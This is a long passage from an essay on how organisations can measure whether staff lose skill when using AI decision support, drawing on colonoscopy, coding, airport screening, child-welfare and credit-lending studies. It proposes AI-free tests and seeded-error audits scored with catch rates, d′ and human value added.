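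The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination before and 0.063 after. They found six cancers before and eight after. So the extra misses were probably mostly less dangerous growths, though advanced adenomas are rare enough that the data can't rule out a rise or fall of nearly half in the rate at which doctors found them.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when they used AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. A doctor used to waiting for a marker could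 search less actively when the AI is off, and still know what an adenoma looks like. The distinction makes no difference to the patient that day, but it matters to the hospital because reminding doctors to search is much cheaper than retraining them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, is probably right to treat the Polish result as a signal, meaning a finding that suggests a hypothesis but can't establish it.

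### Two studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre put AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched similar patients, leaving 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without. They tracked detection with CUSUM charts, which keep a running total of small departures from a baseline. In the examinations without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and those who started lower showed no significant change.

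Three years is much more informative than three months about slow loss. It also gives doctors time to improve for other reasons, such as ordinary practice. If practice would have added 4 points and the AI took away 2, detection without AI would still rise by 2. Only a group of similar doctors who never used the AI could reveal this, and everyone in the study worked both with and without it. The study also left out beginners. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called the result the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors, while noting that developers of the AI system were on the study team. (It also said that the Polish fall was largest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 were very experienced.)

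A dispute then arose over what the Japanese doctors were finding. Henry and East (2026) pointed out in a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, that large adenomas, high-grade adenomas and invasive cancers made up a significantly higher percentage in the group without AI. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it. They suggested that the AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, the adenoma detection rate could stay high while the examination got worse at finding dangerous growths.

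In the *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers said that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. The cancers also averaged about 2 cm across, so large that AI would hardly affect whether a doctor saw them. The researchers therefore thought it more likely that the patients differed in some way the matching had missed. The overall rate of advanced growths was similar, at 4.7% without AI and 4.1% with it.

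The reply reports 79 high-grade adenomas (4.6%) without AI and 72 (3.0%) with it, but 79 out of 2,356 patients is 3.4%. The reply's percentages would make sense if they were shares of all the growths found, because the AI group would then have a larger total that included more small growths. Per patient, high-grade adenomas were almost equally common in the two groups. The difference in cancers remains, and would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. It deserves follow-up, but it is much weaker evidence of distraction than the letter implies.

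The newest study, from Norway, has a different design. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The seven inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. However, the inexperienced doctors' patients were older in the last phase, and after adjustment their detection rate was almost no higher than in the first. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

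Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill. They also suggested why their result conflicts with that of the Polish study (Yuichi Mori co-authored both). The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm from AI may therefore fade once people stop using it, which fits the idea that attention, rather than skill, had changed in Poland. Researchers could check this by looking separately at each Norwegian doctor's first 20 or so examinations after the AI was gone, since an average over several months would hide a short dip.

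But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. The study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm. If the Polish doctors mostly missed very small adenomas, the same change in Norway would barely have shown in the results.

A hospital could reasonably expect no large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors, but still watch for lapses on days when the AI is off. The three studies together involve few centres, and none followed doctors who had trained with AI from the beginning.

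### Losing a skill and never learning it

Randomised experiments outside medicine can assign people to work with or without AI, which the colonoscopy studies could not do for whole careers. But these experiments are short, and most test learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two features with Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, and it scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. According to Lenharo, the AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code.

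These engineers had not lost a skill, because they had never known Trio. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title as the term for this failure to learn, as opposed to deskilling. The failure is a serious problem for an organisation that expects its juniors to check AI-written code in five years, but it does not show that experienced programmers get worse. How people used the AI also seemed to matter. Anthropic, where the two researchers work, reports that the engineers who learned more had asked the AI for explanations, or had asked it conceptual questions while writing the code themselves. They chose to work that way, so they may have learned more because they were keener to learn.

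The experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* come closer to testing whether people lose a skill, since most adults have learned fractions. In the first, participants practised fraction problems with or without AI, and then the researchers removed the AI without warning. The AI group did 17 percentage points worse on the last three problems. But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. Weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying answers, so more of them remained in the AI group than in the other group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before practice, and the gap shrank to 6 points. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points.

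People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, although in the second experiment the difference could have been chance. Part of their poor performance therefore came from not trying. The 61% of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers did 12 points worse than the group without AI, while those who asked for hints did about as well as that group. Participants used the AI for 10 to 15 minutes, were tested immediately, and got no reward for correct answers. Nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day or occur in people whose jobs depend on the result.

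In the school experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, the guided tutor greatly raised practice scores but neither harmed exam results nor, as Tsipursky notes, significantly improved them. Performance with the AI can therefore be a poor measure of what someone has learned. Usage logs have the same weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that they mostly record how people use abilities they already have, and don't show whether anyone is acquiring new ones.

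### What happens during an outage

An unexpected AI outage is an unplanned test of how people work without the system, and they can't prepare for it. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. The researchers found that during outages, agents who had used the assistant were still faster than they had been before they got it.

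After one month of using the AI, agents were hardly faster during an outage than before adoption, but after three months they were clearly faster. Agents who had closely followed the AI's suggestions improved, while those who had often ignored them did not. The agents seem to have learned useful ways of handling customers from the suggestions, which is the opposite of deskilling.

The outage results warrant caution because outages were rare, and the chats that arrived during them may have differed from the usual ones. For individual chats, the researchers could measure only duration, not whether the agent solved the problem, and a shorter chat isn't necessarily a better one. Many of the agents were also new to the job, so they had a lot to learn and few existing skills that could decline.

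To learn from its AI outages, an organisation should log when each one began and ended and which staff it affected. It can then compare their work during the outage with unassisted work on similar cases from before adoption. It also has to count the difficult cases that staff put aside until the system came back. Most outages are too short to provide enough cases, so collecting a useful sample may take a year or more.

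### What separates loss from learning

A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that people learn from AI when they have to decide how to use its advice and then see whether it worked. A support agent reads a suggested reply, perhaps changes it, and sees the customer's reaction within a minute. A student who copies an answer skips the part of the work they would have learned from. Tsipursky proposes roughly this explanation and rightly calls it a hypothesis, because the studies did not vary these conditions separately.

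Colonoscopy may lie in between. The marker can teach a doctor what a flat, pale adenoma looks like. But a doctor who misses one on a day without AI usually gets no feedback, and so has no reason to notice that their attention has slipped. Much office work is similar. A benefits officer who wrongly refuses an application may not hear about the mistake for six months, if at all.

An organisation needs different comparisons to tell these possibilities apart. Experienced staff have lost ability if they do worse than they did on equally difficult cases before adoption. Newcomers have no earlier results, so they should be compared with people who had been in the job equally long but had learned it without AI. If newcomers improve more slowly than those people did, they have learned less but have not lost ability. A drop in performance that disappears after a few days without AI probably comes from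 habit or attention.

### How to run an AI-free test

Before writing any test, the organisation should list the abilities it wants to keep. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that young doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the technology can now deal with many of those complications. Testing them on open surgery every year might have raised an alarm about a skill that was becoming less important, though somebody had to handle the complications in the meantime. The list should therefore cover whatever people would have to do if the AI failed tomorrow and what they need to know to judge its output.

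The test can use live cases with the AI's output hidden, or closed cases that reviewers have decided again, blind, to establish the right answers. Live cases show how people work in practice, but the right answer may take months to emerge. Closed cases are better for measuring a trend because testers can keep the difficulty the same. If a mistake on a live case could hurt someone, the person deciding it should still see the AI's output before acting.

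The first round of testing has to take place before the AI arrives. The Polish results suggest holding another within about three months, since a change in attention may come quickly, and after that testing should continue all year. Suppose an office has 100 caseworkers, and each decides ten closed cases without AI twice a year, on randomly chosen dates. That produces 2,000 decisions a year, which is about enough to detect a fall from 88% to 85% correct from one year to the next if the decisions are close to independent. At 20 minutes a case, the testing takes each person less than seven hours a year.

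The same test is nearly useless for judging individuals. If a person with a true accuracy of 85% were tested on 20 cases a year, the 95% interval around their score would be about 16 percentage points either way. Budzyń and colleagues had the same problem and warned against reading much into individual doctors' results.

Testing is also practice, so it may preserve the skill it measures. To check, the office could leave a random tenth of its staff out of the sessions for the first two years after the baseline round, then test them. If they do worse than their colleagues, the sessions have probably been helping. That would be a good reason to extend the sessions to everyone, but it would also mean that the earlier results had overstated how well the office's staff could work without the AI.

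Every test session should have the same mix of case types, including some rare ones, because people forget what they seldom do. It should also include cases that the AI is known to get wrong, scored separately, because these are where the organisation depends most on human judgment. Testers should also count serious mistakes separately, since the colonoscopy studies show that a single detection rate can easily hide the difference between missing a tiny growth and missing a cancer.

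About a fifth of the cases can be repeats from earlier sessions, given to people who have not seen them. If scores fall only on the new cases, those cases are probably harder, but if scores fall on the repeats too, the staff have probably changed. When a change in the law affects a case, the office has to correct the answers or stop using it.

The office should draw names from everyone who does the work, including the supervisors who settle disputes, rather than ask for volunteers, who will tend to be people who are confident without the AI. Newcomers need a separate score, because hiring 30 beginners would lower the average even if nobody had forgotten anything. The average can also rise when weak staff leave, even if nobody has improved. It therefore helps to report results for staff who were there at the baseline and still are, alongside those for the whole office.

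Staff should know that the programme exists but not when they will be tested, so that they can't prepare. They can get an hour's notice, and the cases should come from a pool large enough that colleagues can't pass on the answers. The room or computer should block other AI tools, or the test may measure how well people use a chatbot. Reporting results only for teams and keeping them out of appraisals and pay also helps a great deal. Otherwise people have a strong reason to revise, and managers have a reason to help them. Revision does no harm in itself, but the test is meant to show what people can do on an ordinary day.

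People may not try hard when the stakes are low. In the fraction experiments, where there was no penalty for skipping a problem, many participants skipped. The office should record abandoned cases separately from wrong ones, along with the time people spent, and compare both with the baseline round. If accuracy has fallen and people also give up sooner, reduced effort is a likely explanation.

If scores fall, a short follow-up can help show whether staff are out of practice or have lost the skill. The office picks a group of staff at random, has them work for two weeks without AI or any teaching, and tests them again on new cases. It should not pick the lowest scorers, because many of them will have had bad luck the first time and would improve anyway. If the group returns to its baseline, people needed only a little practice or a reminder to look for themselves, and if it doesn't, they probably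 need training.

Good scores aren't conclusive either, because people who know they are taking a test may concentrate in a way they no longer do at work. If they do well in the sessions but badly during outages or on ordinary days without AI, they still have the skill but have stopped using it.

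## Testing whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Caseworkers who decide cases well without AI may still approve its wrong recommendations. With AI decision support, their job is mostly review. They see the AI's answer before forming their own, and it is usually right, so the most important skill is noticing when it's wrong. A caseworker who would have checked a payslip while filling in a blank form may never open it if the screen already shows a recommendation to approve. Testing caseworkers without AI can't reveal this problem, because they have no recommendation to review.

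Gaube and colleagues call this task error detection and distinguish it from taking over when an AI fails. They think success depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A low score may therefore mean, for example, that the file contained no evidence of the error or that an override requires three signatures, even if the staff are as good at spotting errors as before.

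### Four measures

The office needs to know, for each recommendation, whether it was right and whether the reviewer overrode it. It can then calculate:

error-catch rate = wrong recommendations corrected / all wrong recommendations

false-override rate = right recommendations overridden / all right recommendations

override precision = wrong recommendations corrected / all overrides

A false override occurs when a reviewer overrides a correct recommendation. The formulas fit yes-or-no decisions, where overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one. When there are more than two options, a reviewer can notice an error but replace it with another wrong answer, so the office should count errors noticed and errors corrected separately.

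The catch rate is not enough by itself, because someone who overrides everything catches every error. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") combines it with the false-override rate:

d′ = z(error-catch rate) − z(false-override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If reviewers override right and wrong recommendations equally often, d′ is 0, which means they can't tell the two apart. The better they can, the higher d′ is.

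The measure comes from signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying to people who oversee AI. The theory separates sensitivity, meaning how well people detect errors, from response bias, meaning how readily they report an error given the same evidence. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because training may help staff who can't see the errors but won't do much for staff who see them and believe their manager dislikes overrides.

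### A decline that the usual figures hide

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. At first, reviewers correct 30 of the wrong ones and override 10 right ones. A few years later, they correct only 15 and override 25 right ones. The last column shows what happens if the AI then improves.

| | At first | Later | Later, with a better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 | 20 |
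| Wrong recommendations corrected | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Override rate | 4.0% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Error-catch rate | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| False-override rate | 1.1% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Override precision | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| d′ | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Correct final decisions | 97.0% | 94.0% | 97.6% |

The override rate stays at 4% while the AI stays the same, so a manager who tracks only that rate, as courts often do, sees no change. But the catch rate has halved, and d′ has fallen from 2.56 (0.25 + 2.31) to 1.42 (−0.52 + 1.94). An audit of final decisions would still reveal the problem, because their accuracy has dropped by 3 points.

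Once the AI improves, that audit no longer helps. Reviewers miss 14 of the AI's errors and add 10 of their own, which leaves 24 wrong decisions. Accuracy is 97.6%, which is higher than at the start. If reviewers had still caught 60% of the AI's errors, accuracy would have been 98.2%. The AI alone would have reached 98.0%, so the reviewers now make the decisions slightly worse.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using AI across ten datasets, which covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In the first, people saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the second, a person and the AI decided separately, and another person settled any disagreement. The second method was about 12 percentage points less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong, but about 4.5 points more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.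 An organisation that switched from the first method to the second would therefore become more accurate overall but correct fewer of the AI's errors.

A lower catch rate after an upgrade doesn't prove that the reviewers have changed. The better AI may have stopped making obvious mistakes, leaving only subtle ones. Errors have also become rarer, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe this low-prevalence effect as very hard to get rid of. To separate these explanations, the office has to test reviewers on equally difficult errors before and after the upgrade.

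There is also a problem with d′ itself. The formula assumes that the evidence varies equally from case to case whether or not there is an error. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this with 31 airport security officers. When the officers followed an instruction to report prohibited items more readily, their d′ fell, although there was no reason to think that their ability had changed. An alternative measure stayed constant:

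d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(error-catch rate) − s × z(false-override rate)]

The researchers recommend always reporting d_a alongside d′, with s set to 0.5. In the example, d_a falls from 1.8 to 0.6 while the AI stays the same, so the conclusion holds.

The flaw in d′ can hide a slow decline. Suppose s is 0.5, and reviewers lose none of their ability but become more reluctant to override the AI. Their false-override rate might drop from 1.1% to 0.1% and their catch rate from 60% to about 45%, yet their d′ would rise from 2.6 to almost 3.0. The value of 0.5 comes from X-ray images and may not suit benefit claims, so the office should always report the catch rate as well as d′.

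### Why natural errors are not enough

An office that examines only its overrides can work out override precision but not the catch rate, because the missed errors are among the recommendations that reviewers accepted. It could find them by having people re-decide a random sample of cases blind, but this works badly when the AI is more accurate than those people. Suppose the AI is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the re-deciders are right 90% of the time, whether or not the AI is. They will disagree with the AI on 45 of its 50 errors, but also on 95 of its right answers. About two-thirds of the apparent AI errors would be human errors, and someone would have to resolve all 140 disagreements to tell which.

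With seeded errors, the office knows the right answers beforehand and needs far fewer cases than with natural errors. By the same formula as for the baseline samples, detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% takes about 384 errors in each period. If the AI is wrong in 3% of cases, the office would have to establish the right answer in about 12,800 cases per period to find that many natural errors. Detecting a fall from 60% to 30% takes only about 40 errors per period.

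### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for more than 20 years. Their system, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it, in case it also contains a real threat. EU rules require screeners who score too low to take extra training.

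*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that the scores were consistent enough to compare people who screened checked luggage, but not those who screened cabin bags. The largest evaluation, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. It analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 cabin-baggage screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat image to 2.9% of bags.

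The researchers compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A projection score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, so the scores do reflect screeners' ability to find real items. But the projections were easier than the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of projections will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

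The share of projections that screeners caught rose over the four years. Screeners may have improved through training and experience, or they may have got used to the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They also could not calculate d′, because they had no usable count of false alarms. The system recorded only how many bags screeners rejected, and many of those were rejected for items such as a large bottle of shampoo or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray.

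The X-ray machines in this study had no automatic explosive detection, so the screeners searched the images themselves rather than reviewing an AI's answers. Airports are a good model for how to plant errors, but their results don't show how reliance on AI changes over time.

### How to plant errors in an office

The best source of seeded errors is the AI's own past mistakes, because they resemble the ones reviewers will meet. The office can take closed cases in which the AI later turned out to be wrong, change the names and dates, and put them back in the queue. Everything on the screen has to fit the wrong recommendation, including the score, the reasons and any highlighted passages. Some of the seeded errors should be failures to raise a warning, since a missing warning can mislead a reviewer as badly as a false one.

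A competent reviewer must be able to find the error in the file. Before using a seed, the office should give the case to a few qualified people without the recommendation and drop the seed if none of them gets the case right. It should also record how difficult each seed is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted hidden defects in code written by an AI agent. Participants fixed the easiest defect 75% of the time and the hardest 8% of the time. An office that used easy seeds one year and hard ones the next could record a sharp drop in its catch rate with no change in its staff. Because seeds vary in difficulty, 384 answers to five seeds are also much less informative than 384 answers to 60 seeds.

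The queue also needs recycled cases with right recommendations, or staff may learn that any case that looks recycled contains an error. These cases also add to the count of false overrides, a count the airport didn't have. If an office with 10,000 cases a year plants 384 errors and 384 right recommendations, and each case takes 20 minutes to review, the test takes about 256 hours of staff time a year.

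As with AI-free tests, that is enough to judge the office but not each person. Buser and colleagues needed 93 projections per screener in the first six months for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last six months they needed 189, because most screeners were scoring so high that their scores differed little. If 100 caseworkers share 384 seeded errors a year, each sees about four and would need almost 50 years to see 189.

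Planting closed cases can't harm an applicant as long as the software blocks every resulting letter, payment or refusal. Someone outside the team should hold the list of planted cases and check each day that none has got past the block. The office also has to keep the planted cases out of its ordinary statistics and out of any data a developer will use to retrain the AI.

Planting a false recommendation in a live case is more realistic and more dangerous. The software would have to hold the decision, reveal the test and show the genuine recommendation before anything took effect. Airport screeners look at the same bag again after a test, but a caseworker who has just argued in writing for the wrong answer may find it hard to reconsider the case with an open mind. A colleague should therefore make the real decision. Nobody should run these tests on urgent cases, or where a failure to reveal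 the test could cause someone to lose a home or miss a diagnosis.

Staff will learn to recognise planted cases if they differ noticeably from real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images with projected threats, and 34% of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. A weapon might cut through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 65% of projections onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those onto bags. In an office, the clue might be a reference number out of sequence, an applicant who never telephones, or a name that is missing from another database.

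To check whether reviewers can recognize planted cases, the office can let them mark any case they suspect is a test. They will mark some real cases too, but if they mark planted ones much more often, the office should look separately at the planted cases that nobody suspected. It can also compare the catch rate for planted errors with the rate for natural errors in a small sample of blind re-decisions, as the airport compared projections with covert tests.

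Even well-disguised seeds have the side effect of making people better at finding errors. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a rare letter T among Ls. The students found more Ts when the researchers mixed in extra trials that contained a T and then pointed it out. In a second experiment, with two target letters, the benefit was larger for whichever letter appeared more often in the extra trials. Further tests suggested that the benefit came from making the letter seem more common, not from the feedback.

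If caseworkers respond similarly, an office that plants many forged payslips will get better at spotting them and perhaps no better at anything else. That improvement is useful, but the catch rate for planted cases will overstate how well staff catch other errors. To limit this, the office should keep the share of planted cases constant from year to year and vary the types of error. Planting more cases after a bad year may be sensible, but it makes the next year's result hard to compare with earlier ones.

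### What people do with wrong advice

In experiments, researchers can give people wrong advice without endangering anyone. In the best-known example, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they got most of the misleading cases wrong. The study shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong more often than a real system's would be and no patient depended on the answers.

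An AI can do as much damage by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. They typically found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when they worked with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but this comparison is more useful than a catch rate alone because it shows what the same readers could do without the misleading advice.

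Language models add a further difficulty because they present their conclusions in fluent prose. In a recent trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious mistakes into the advice for three cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it, but it does show that completing such a course is poor evidence that someone will catch errors.

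People can also err by rejecting good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why, and poor prompting may explain part of the gap. The datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed show the rejection more directly. When people disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. They were therefore only slightly more likely to reject wrong advice (80%) than right advice (66%), which works out at a d′ of roughly 0.4. (This covers only disagreements, so it isn't comparable with the 2.6 in the office example.)

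The radiologists followed bad advice, while the people in these datasets ignored good advice. One likely reason for the difference is that in several of the datasets people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and most people are reluctant to change an answer they have already given. If so, an office could abruptly change its catch rate by changing whether staff see the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Seeded errors should go through the same screens and steps as real work, and the office should log any changes to those screens and steps.

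A coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows where review breaks down. Each of 36 participants faced two hidden defects, and in the 71 cases with usable results, they fixed 28. Most of the failures weren't due to laziness, since participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases. But they often reran an example that could not have exposed the defect, or asked the AI to check its own code. In five cases, a participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Counting checks or asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor substitute for planting errors.

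Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how they had done. A visible failure may also have made them more alert for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. This is weak evidence, because only six people contributed to the 1 of 11. Still, an office should probably not treat a test of its reviewers as typical if it was run the week after a publicised AI mistake.

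All of these experiments took place over hours or days, so none of them can show a trend.

### A real fault in Allegheny County

Sometimes an organisation plants errors by accident. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will enter care or that someone will call about the child again. Staff then decide whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk of entering care is high enough, they need a supervisor's approval not to send one.

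For some time, a fault made the tool read certain entries in the county's records as zero, so staff saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores. Staff had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In a more rigorous analysis under the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a slight automation bias in the cases that needed approval. Overall, staff overrode the tool appropriately in most cases and avoided overlooking children whose scores were too low.

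The hotline staff did much better than the radiologists, and they were making real decisions. They had an advantage because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, whereas the radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly read. A reviewer with a separate source of information can notice that something is wrong.

The result isn't strictly an error-catch rate, because many of the wrong scores were only slightly off, and a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have produced, not if it was wrong about the child. Staff could also have a good reason to depart from a correct score. The direction of the error may matter too. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were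 mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. An office should therefore report its catch rate separately for errors that favour applicants and errors that harm them.

Staff turnover can change the pattern of overrides as well as average test scores. A later study of the same hotline, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found that senior staff sent investigators more often than junior and temporary staff, even for calls with the same characteristics and displayed score.

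The fault also came early in the tool's life, when many of the staff would have remembered working without it. A similar fault ten years later, among staff who had always worked with a score, would be a better test for hollowing. Any organisation can prepare for such a test by storing every recommendation exactly as staff saw it, together with the data and model version behind it. When it discovers a fault, it can recalculate the recommendations and see which of the wrong ones its staff accepted.

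## Measuring what human judgment adds to the recommendation: evidence from credit

An error-catch rate shows whether reviewers notice the AI's mistakes, but not whether their interventions, good and bad together, leave the organisation better off. For that it needs to know the human value added, or how much better the results are than if it had followed the AI every time. For right-or-wrong decisions, the formula is:

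human value added = (wrong recommendations corrected − right recommendations overridden) / all recommendations

In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, reviewers at first corrected 30 errors and overrode 10 right answers, which raised accuracy by 2 percentage points. Later they corrected 15 errors and overrode 25 right answers, which lowered it by 1 point.

Human value added can also fall when the reviewers are as good as before. Once the AI in that example improved, even reviewers who still caught 60% of its errors would have added only 0.2 points, because it made fewer errors for them to correct. An organisation should therefore always report the AI's accuracy alongside human value added. If human value added falls while the AI does equally well on similar cases, the cause is probably a change in the reviewers.

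Credit suits this measure because a lender records the recommendation, the officer's decision and the repayments. The results are also measured in money, so a lender can compare the loss from a bad loan with the loss from turning away a good customer. Lenders have also used automated recommendations for a long time. According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released automated underwriting systems in the mid-1990s, and lenders used them for about two thirds of new US mortgages in 2023.

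### The loans nobody made

Even in credit, half of the evidence can be missing because of selective labels, since refused applicants have no loan to repay. Suppose officers decide 1,000 applications with advice from an AI:

| | Officer approves | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends approval | 600 loans, repayment known | 100 applications, repayment unknown |
| AI recommends refusal | 100 loans, of which 6 default | 200 applications, repayment unknown |

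If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default loses $9,000, the officers earned $40,000 on the 100 loans they made against the AI's advice. The 200 applications that both the officers and the AI refused don't matter, since following the AI would have given the same result. But nobody knows what the officers gained or lost on the 100 applications they refused against its advice. If 5 of those applicants would have defaulted, the officers gave up $50,000 of profit, and their decisions earned $10,000 less overall than following the AI would have. If 20 would have defaulted, the officers avoided a loss of $100,000, and their decisions earned $140,000 more.

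The surest remedy is to approve some of those 100 applications at random and see whether the borrowers repay. One micro-lending platform went further and approved every applicant for a time. Approving loans this way costs money, and a loan that someone can't repay also hurts the borrower, so it is best kept to small loans. It is also slow, because a precise estimate requires many loans. If 10 of 100 randomly approved applicants default, the 95% interval for the true default rate runs from about 4% to 16%.

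A lender can also compare lenient and strict officers, provided it assigns applications to them at random. Suppose a strict officer approves 70 of every 100 applicants, and 4% of those default, while a lenient officer approves 80, and 5% default. The strict officer then has 2.8 defaults and the lenient one has 4, so the ten extra approvals led to 1.2 extra defaults, a rate of 12%. This rate suggests how the applicants whom strict officers refuse would have repaid. However, it assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves. If one of them has become careless and approves different people, the estimate is no longer valid, so the method can fail when judgment is declining, which is what the lender is trying to detect.

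The last option is to calculate bounds. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the 100 refused applicants might have defaulted, so human value added lies between −$60,000 and +$940,000. This range is too wide to be useful, but a lender can narrow it with assumptions it is willing to defend. Suppose 4% of the applicants approved by both the officers and the AI defaulted. The lender might assume that the refused applicants were at least that risky, but that no more than 30% of them would have defaulted. The range is then −$20,000 to +$240,000. It still includes zero, so it doesn't establish whether the officers added value, but if the lender makes the same assumptions every year, it can see whether the range moves.

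### A lender that brought people back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures what loan officers add to an AI's recommendations, using data from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI examines over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the decision. The study covers 18,490 credit lines that 24 officers approved in 2024.

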